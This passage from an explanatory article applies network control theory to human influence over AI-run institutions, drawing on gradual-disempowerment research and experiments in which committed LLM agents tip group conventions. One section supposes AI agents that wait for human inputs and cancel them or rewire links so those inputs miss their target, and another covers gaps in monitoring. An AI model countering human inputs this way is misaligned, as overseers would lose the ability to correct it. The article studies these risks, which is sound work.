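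*Realistic Control of Network Dynamics* (Cornelius, Kath and Motter, 2013) presents a method for finding such pushes in large networks, where mapping the basins is infeasible. It assumes that the controller can change some nodes once, within given limits. The method simulates the uncontrolled system and finds the moment at which it comes closest to the desired attractor. It then calculates which small, permitted change to the starting state would bring that point closer, applies the change in the simulation and repeats the process. Once the simulated system reaches the attractor by itself, the sum of these changes is applied to the network as a single push.

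They tested the method on a 60-node model of a blood cancer in which certain immune cells fail to die. The model has one healthy stable state, in which the diseased cell dies, and two cancerous ones that differ in a single node. With 31 nodes open to intervention, the method rescued 67% of 10,000 states that would otherwise have led to cancer. It then kept only the nodes with the largest changes, and an average of 3.4 nodes was enough to rescue the same states. Some interventions pushed nodes away from their healthy values, which would be hard to guess from the target state alone.

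In a model of the New England power grid with ten generators, 43 of 92 simulated line faults caused the generators to lose their common frequency. By adjusting only the generators' speeds after the fault, the method saved the network in 27 of those 43 cases. Resetting the speeds to those of the target state failed for the fault described in detail, because the generators' phases were still wrong.

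These results don't give control energies to compare with e^(n/m). The method changes states instantly, and in the usual model an instant change of any size takes infinite energy, because energy rises in inverse proportion to the time allowed. Liu and Barabási warn that with an inaccurate model the method may send the system into the wrong basin. They also say it is unclear how to choose the nodes that minimize either their number or the energy.

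### Overriding one node in every loop

Sometimes researchers know a network's links but not its equations. Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016) addressed this case in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, using a theorem by Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues. A feedback vertex set is a set of nodes that contains at least one node from every loop. If a controller forces these nodes to behave exactly as they do in a chosen attractor, the rest of the network converges to that attractor, whatever the equations, provided that every node's own activity decays and stays bounded. The controller also has to override nodes without incoming links, since no other node can set them.

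Once the controller overrides a node in every loop, the remaining nodes form no loops and can be put in an order where each receives signals only from overridden nodes and earlier ones. The first settles into its behaviour in the attractor, whatever its starting state. The second then receives the right signals and does the same, and so on to the last.

In gene-regulation networks, this method requires control of 1% to 18% of the nodes, compared with 75% to 96% for structural controllability. In some social networks, it requires more nodes than structural controllability does, and in networks within organizations it can require more than half. Which method needs fewer nodes depends on the network's branches and loops. For a hub that regulates a thousand genes, this method needs one override, while structural controllability needs almost a thousand independent inputs. A network with many interlocking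 loops may need many overrides but only one input.

The theorem covers every possible set of equations, so a particular system may need fewer overrides. In a model of the genes that divide a fruit-fly embryo into segments, the method required overriding 52 nodes, but 16 were enough to restore the normal pattern. In a simpler on-off model, 12 were enough instead of 14. In the chain of people with two stable views, each person's view reinforces itself near zero. This counts as a loop, so the general rule would require overriding everyone, although one push is enough.

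Zañudo and colleagues leave open how to build an input that carries out the overrides and how hard the system is to steer. Overriding even a single node can be demanding, because the controller has to counter every signal the node receives while the override lasts.

### Restarting a failed network

Repairing the links of a collapsed network does not always restart it, because the collapsed state may itself be stable. Sanhedrai, in *Network resuscitation*, describes a remedy in which the controller holds one node at a high level of activity. This raises the activity of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, until the whole network is in the basin of attraction of the active state and the controller can release the node.

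Whether holding one node at a fixed level can restart a network depends on how well each layer of nodes activates the next. In simulated cells whose genes activate one another with an average link strength of 0.7, no level of forcing restarted the network when a node's neighbours had three further links on average. When they had ten, the threshold was 1, so holding one gene at 0.9 left the network inactive and holding it at 1.1 reactivated it. The same kind of threshold appeared on maps of protein interactions in yeast and human cells.

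Links that suppress activity make the choice of node matter more. In a model of 568 species of gut bacteria, about three quarters of the interactions were competitive. Raising the population of *Bifidobacterium bifidum* revived the whole community, while raising that of *Pseudomonas putida*, which could activate almost as many species, had only a local effect. Raising *P. putida* also revived the community after simulated supplements of three nutrients removed much of the competition.

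Sanhedrai and Havlin (2022), in *Sustaining a network by controlling a fraction of nodes*, calculated the smallest share of nodes that must be controlled to keep a network active at a given level of connectivity. Controlling a share of the nodes instead of just one considerably widened the range of networks that a controller could sustain.

### States the system already favours

Basin switching, loop overrides and revival all lead to states that the system can hold by itself. Sanhedrai describes the push as reactivating functions that the system already has. The cancer model has three stable states in a space of 54 changing variables. Cornelius and colleagues also used a memory network of 64 oscillators that stores seven letter-shaped patterns. Their method moved the network from one letter to the next, sometimes with a few wrong pixels, but it cannot make the network keep an arbitrary picture.

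If the desired state is not an attractor, the controller has to keep applying inputs or change the network itself. Continued inputs are again subject to the limit on how many quantities a few inputs can hold at chosen levels. Pinning can do somewhat more because the controller chooses the common value s, but it also relies on the nodes' tendency to converge.

Even an existing attractor may be unreachable within the permitted limits. Cornelius and colleagues failed to rescue a third of the pre-cancerous states and 16 of the 43 faulty grids. D'Souza and colleagues add that the borders between basins can be fractal, so that points in different basins lie arbitrarily close together. A slight error or a little noise may then decide which attractor the system reaches.

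### When the linear answer is too optimistic

Nonlinearity doesn't always help. Suppose that a campaigner reaches only the first of two colleagues, and that the second responds to the first with diminishing returns:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + tanh(x₁).

Because tanh(x₁) never exceeds 1, x₂ can never rise from rest to 0.5, so no amount of energy can move the second colleague to 0.6. The linear model replaces tanh(x₁) with x₁, which is almost equal to it near rest, and predicts that the move takes an energy of 11.5 if the first colleague may end up anywhere. This example and the chain of people who switch one after another show that no single growth law holds for all nonlinear networks.

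The linear driver counts can also be too low. D'Souza and colleagues describe *structural accessibility*, a counterpart of structural controllability for nonlinear systems. Its conditions on the pattern of links are almost the same, except that a node's own dynamics do not count as a link that helps meet them. The argument that one input is enough because every node decays at its own rate therefore does not apply to nonlinear systems. Accessibility is also generally weaker than controllability, because a system that can move in every dimension may still be unable to reach every state.

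Steering through few drivers can also send a network's state on long detours, outside the range where a linear model is reliable. Driving every node is a common way to reduce this problem. *Habit learning is associated with efficiently controlled network dynamics* (2025), a study of macaque monkeys, linearizes brain activity around its current operating point and calculates control energy with inputs at all nodes. The exponential growth in energy caused by having few drivers cannot arise in this setup, so the resulting energies cannot be used to predict what a handful of electrodes could do.

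Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues conclude that linear structural methods generally guarantee neither an energy-efficient solution nor a control law that makes nonlinear nodes follow a chosen path. In simulations, they used feedback to steer networks of chaotic oscillators towards a periodic rhythm. One scheme measures and drives each controlled oscillator separately. The other groups the oscillators in pairs and measures only one of each pair, which halves the number of measurement sites for the same number of driven nodes. The paired scheme worked over a narrower range of conditions. In both schemes, the links could spread the effect of the inputs to oscillators that received none, although stronger coupling did not always help. *Tempological Control of Network Dynamics* (2025) also studies control in networks of oscillators.

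## What the result implies when people hold few inputs to AI-run systems, 2025 to 2026

Some researchers expect that as AI takes over more work and decisions, people will keep their votes, property and legal authority but lose most of their influence. People would resemble a controller who holds a few driver nodes in a network that has grown much larger. Whether the effort needed for control would grow exponentially depends on how institutions work and what people want from them.

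### Formal levers that lose their force

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with their wishes. Explicit influence includes voting, strikes and boycotts. Implicit influence exists because these systems cannot run without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Companies need workers, whose pay funds much of what consumers buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence matters more and that people easily overlook it because every society so far has had it.

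AI could remove this implicit influence by replacing the people. A government that lives off taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less, much as governments with large oil revenues do today. The explicit controls would remain but weaken. Politicians might still pass laws, for example, but rely on AI systems to draft them and explain existing law. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies and governments that insist on human decisions fall behind faster rivals. Remedies can also backfire. For example, a state that shares out the wealth AI produces gains economic leverage over its citizens.

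In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In the severe one, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

Later work develops the idea that people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which institutions that treat human judgement as a bottleneck delegate more to AI, people lose the ability to challenge decisions, and further delegation then looks reasonable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 to 1 and counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will compete with human-AI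 teams before they compete with AI alone. The output of such teams may already reflect human values less well.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, allows that some versions could be good, such as one in which benevolent AI systems manage a flourishing society.

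Kulveit and colleagues suggest that new frameworks might draw on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science, but they use no control theory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even if it covers only military systems.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to control theory, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal. But the definition is deliberately broader than those used in engineering, because a government or a teacher can be in control without the physical interventions that engineering definitions require.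 Applying minimum control energy to human influence is therefore an inference from the mathematics, not a published finding.

### What follows if institutions behave like the model

Suppose that people hold m independent inputs to a stable linear system with n nodes. Suppose also that the system is normal or nearly so, and that the effects of past inputs fade at some minimum rate however large the system gets. If m stays fixed while n increases, the energy needed to reach some outcomes grows at least exponentially with n/m. In some networks, the energy can stay bounded if people instead hold inputs at a fixed share of the nodes, in suitable places. Energy here is the sum of the squared inputs, which may not be the right measure of effort for votes or money.

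For example, suppose people hold 100 inputs to a symmetric system in which the slowest pattern loses a tenth of its strength per step. By Penzl's bound, reaching the hardest outcome at unit distance takes an energy of at least 176 when the system has 1,000 nodes, and at least 8 × 10³⁴ when it has 10,000. The bound rises even though people keep all 100 inputs. This resembles the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people keep what they have while the system grows around them. The bound would stop rising if no more nodes were added.

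The ratio n/m can also rise without the network growing, if people lose inputs they already have. Workers and officials who use their own judgement act like inputs at many nodes. If AI systems replace the people at all but ten nodes of a 1,000-node system, the bound is again 8 × 10³⁴. In this model, losing this implicit influence is worse than failing to gain new inputs.

Here, m is the number of independent inputs, not the number of people. Ten million voters in a yes-or-no referendum supply one input, because the system receives only their combined answer. Ten million shoppers who buy different things supply many more if their purchases affect different parts of the economy.

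### Chains of command

The exponential limit may not hold if influence flows mainly one way and gains strength as it travels. Many institutions send orders mainly downwards, and some groups of AI agents may be similar. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that interactions between agents on Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, are highly hierarchical.

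In a simple model of an organization, each office passes every order to two offices below it and then forgets it. If orders keep their full strength, an input of 1 at the top moves each of the 1,024 offices ten levels below by one unit, for an energy of 1. If each level passes on only 80% of an order's strength, the same result takes an energy of 87, and if each level passes on half, it takes about a million. But no input at the top, however large, can make two offices on the same level do different things.

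Sending a uniform order down a chain of command therefore takes little control energy, but more selective control requires inputs further down. Amplification also builds up over distance, and hierarchies are usually wide and shallow, so it has less room to do so.

Institutions also influence one another in both directions. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies lobby governments, governments regulate companies, and culture shapes and responds to both. These loops make the whole system less like a chain, even if each organization in it is a chain. Nobody has measured how close an economy or a government is to being a normal network, so this part of the inference remains open.

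### Particular outcomes and broad ones

People may not need to reach every possible outcome. They may care about a few totals or averages, such as household income or the number of crimes, and leave the details to the system. *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (2025) works with the energy needed to reach chosen outputs. If the outputs are y = Cx, the matrix CWC′ takes the place of W, and the energy is

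E = y′(CWC′)⁻¹y.

In the example of the two colleagues, raising their average opinion by one unit takes an energy of 8, while bringing each opinion to exactly one unit takes 32.

The difference is far greater in large systems. Suppose that every node's state fades at rate δ and that the links only redistribute influence, leaving the total unchanged. With unlimited time, raising the average of all n nodes by one unit takes an energy of

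2δn²/m.

For δ = 0.1 and 100 inputs, the energy is 2,000 for 1,000 nodes and 200,000 for 10,000 nodes. Making the system ten times larger multiplies the energy by 100. This is a real loss of influence, but the growth is far slower than exponential.

As with target nodes, the exponential bound then depends on the number of quantities steered per input. If people use 100 inputs to steer 100 or fewer quantities, the bound implies no growth in control energy, although the distance between the inputs and those quantities may still make the required energy high.

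The energy needed also depends on which combinations of changes people want. *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention* (2026) averages the minimum energy over the changes that a controller is likely to want. If a campaigner always wants to move both colleagues one unit in the same direction, the average energy is 32. If the campaigner is equally likely to want them moved in the same direction or in opposite directions, the average is 64.

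In everyday economic life, people mostly seek broad outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a consumer who can reliably buy coffee without directing the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it. Chin and colleagues note that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. But some political aims are specific, such as reversing one harmful rule without disturbing the others, or protecting one small group.

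Reaching a broad outcome once may not be enough. If the system's resting point drifts away from what people want, they have to keep using their inputs to counter the drift. With 100 inputs, they can hold at most 100 independent quantities at chosen levels.

### AI agents that carry out instructions

The inference counts only inputs that people hold directly. An AI agent that follows a person's instructions can act as another human input, so m may grow along with the system. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully while remaining competitive.

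In the ring whose energy stayed at about 40 for any length, half the nodes were drivers. If obedient agents operated those drivers, a few people could in principle steer a ring of any size. But each agent would need its own instruction, because one command copied to every agent is still one input. For a ring of 10,000 nodes, a person writing one instruction a minute would need more than 80 hours to instruct all 5,000 agents once.

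The obvious solution is to state the overall goal and let the agents work out their own parts. Control then depends on how well the agents interpret that goal, which is why Chin and colleagues require the goals of subsystems to fit the larger goal. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, especially when the agents interact with one another and with their own subagents. It also warns that oversight is costly and reduces the benefit of letting agents work alone.

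AI agents that obey people are the strongest reason to doubt that human influence must require exponentially more control energy. The theorem's bound depends on the number of independent inputs, regardless of whether a person or a reliable machine applies them.

### Agents with other goals

The theorem assumes a single controller and a system that follows fixed rules, which can include some forms of resistance. For example, a controller can bring a node with dx/dt = −x + u from rest to 1 with an energy of 2. If an AI agent at the node always pushes back with nine times the node's current state, the controller needs an energy of 20. The agent has only changed an entry of A from −1 to −10, so the usual formulas still apply.

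Unlike a passive network, an agent that plans may wait for the human input and cancel it, or change the links so that the input no longer reaches its target. Because the agent's actions then depend on what people do, x_f′W⁻¹x_f no longer gives the minimum energy needed to reach the target state x_f, and reaching it may be impossible with any amount of energy.

In their disempowerment argument, Kulveit and colleagues say the economy as a whole could drift away from human interests even if every AI system does what its users ask. The linear model fits this scenario better than a deliberate takeover, but it doesn't explain the drift. It gives the minimum energy needed to move a system away from its resting point and doesn't show whether that point is good for people.

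### Watching a few points

A symmetric network is as hard to observe from a few nodes as it is to steer from them. In the 10,000-node example, people who watched only 100 nodes through noisy measurements could not reconstruct some past states accurately enough to be useful. Some shifts in an AI-run system could therefore go unnoticed even if every sensor worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* raises a similar concern on other grounds, that people may not detect small losses of control until they have already given up authority.

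Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking quantities such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Such statistics combine information from many nodes, so they avoid much of the difficulty. They can still miss changes that cancel out in the total, such as one group gaining influence at another's expense.

Someone at the top of a chain of command can send orders to every level but learns about the result only if reports come back up.

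### Committed minorities among language models

Experiments on groups of AI agents have so far tested whether some members can bring the whole group to one common choice, which is easier than steering it to an arbitrary state. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment in which 24 or 48 copies of a language model played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered only their last few interactions and did not know they belonged to a group.

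The experimenters started each group in full agreement on one name, then added committed agents who always chose the other. They increased the number of committed agents until the group switched. In most of the models, one name was stronger, meaning groups starting without a convention tended to settle on it.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the stronger name | Needed to overturn the weaker name |
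|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. In Llama 3.1, the group abandoned the weaker name even without committed agents. A few inputs were enough when the group already leaned towards the new name, much as a small push can move a system into a nearby basin of attraction. When the group leaned the other way, changing the name sometimes took a majority.

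These groups were small, and the result depends on size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that above a critical size, chance hardly affects which convention a group adopts. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) adds that the number of committed agents needed to tip a group settles at a fixed share of its size. A fixed number of inputs therefore eventually fails as the group grows. At a threshold of 3%, 100 committed agents can tip a group of 3,000 but not one of 10,000. The number required grows only in proportion to the group, but any smaller number fails, however long the agents persist.

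Flint and colleagues measured the threshold for every pair among eight conventions. In groups of DeepSeek agents, a committed 3% was enough to replace one convention with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. One target convention could not be reached directly by a committed group of any size, only through an intermediate convention. Fewer than 10% of routes through a single intermediate convention reduced the total commitment needed.

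### Influence that remains after the agents leave

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested whether a temporary push can have a permanent effect. They showed each agent the current opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the probability of choosing the first position was close to

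½(1 + tanh[β(m̄ + h)]),

where m̄ is the group's average opinion from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias. If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, the group has two stable states, one of them against its own bias. The largest bias that still allows this is

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

which is about 0.27 for β = 2. More than 60% of the pairs fell within this range for one model, Gemma 3 27B.

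In one such case, 35 stubborn agents shifted the opinion of 50 regular agents, who kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. In a case outside the range, 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect on a group of 50. De Marzo and colleagues describe the numbers needed as small, but the 35 agents made up 41% of the combined group. Their result is therefore better evidence that brief inputs can shift a group than that few inputs can.

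*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that coordinated agents shifted the beliefs of simulated populations by 12.5% to 33.2%, depending on the topic, and that some of the shift could persist after the agents withdrew.

### Hubs reduce the number of agents, not their share of conversations

The strongest evidence that a few well-placed inputs can steer a network comes from Passaro and colleagues. They simulated the naming game on networks of 10,000 agents, using behaviour that earlier researchers had extracted from four language models. In the most uneven network, the median threshold was 3% when committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were placed at the nodes with the fewest links.

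Hubs were often poor drivers in the linear results because their neighbours all receive much the same signal, but that is an advantage when the goal is to spread one convention.

The link counts explain most of the difference between the three placements. The best-connected 2.5% of agents average 55 links, compared with 8.6 for the whole network, so they hold about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents holds the same share, and the 35% with the fewest links hold nearly as much. The committed agents therefore take part in roughly the same share of conversations in all three cases. A similar calculation for the more even network gives about 13% for each placement. A few people at the hubs could therefore tip a group only if they kept up with a large share of its conversations, which is hard when the other members are machines.

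The results also included extremes that the medians don't show. With Llama agents, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 overturned the weaker convention in six of nine word pairs. In seven other cases, all with committed agents at poorly connected nodes, the convention changed only when every agent was committed. Conventions were usually easier to overturn in networks than in groups where everyone could meet everyone, but Llama's stronger conventions were harder to overturn in networks.

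*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies a single persuader in networks modelled on real social ties. Its design does not separate the effect of an agent's position from that of the agent's initial opinion, so the results can't show how much a good position helps.

### When stubborn agents only divide the group

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Dhayalkar measured how eight small language models revise their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's view, then used the results to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. When 10% of the agents stubbornly held a confidence of 0.95, the whole population's average confidence moved by at most 0.15. The stubborn agents mostly prevented agreement. With Llama agents, the share of runs ending in consensus fell from 100% to zero.

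Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. The naming game rewards agents for matching one another, so once enough of them switch, the rest have a reason to follow. Dhayalkar's agents judged claims and gained nothing by agreeing. Small groups of committed agents may therefore change conventions more easily than beliefs.

Dhayalkar also tested the linear model. Between 5% and 24% of the revisions moved away from the other agent's opinion. The matrix A can represent this with negative links, but the size and even the direction of an agent's response depended on the opinions involved and on how the message was worded, so no single fixed A describes the group. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average.

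Connectivity may still determine how fast a group agrees. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents did not follow the standard averaging model. Their disagreement still shrank exponentially at a rate that depended on the network's second-largest eigenvalue, as linear theory predicts. Linear theory may therefore predict how fast such agents agree better than it predicts the outcome they reach.

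In Dhayalkar's simulations, changing only the wording of the messages moved the final average by as much as 0.85, with the same network and starting opinions. Someone who controls the agents' wording could therefore have far more influence than someone who controls a tenth of the agents. In the linear model, controlling the wording would mean changing A instead of supplying an input, and the minimum-energy formula doesn't measure the effort needed to change A.
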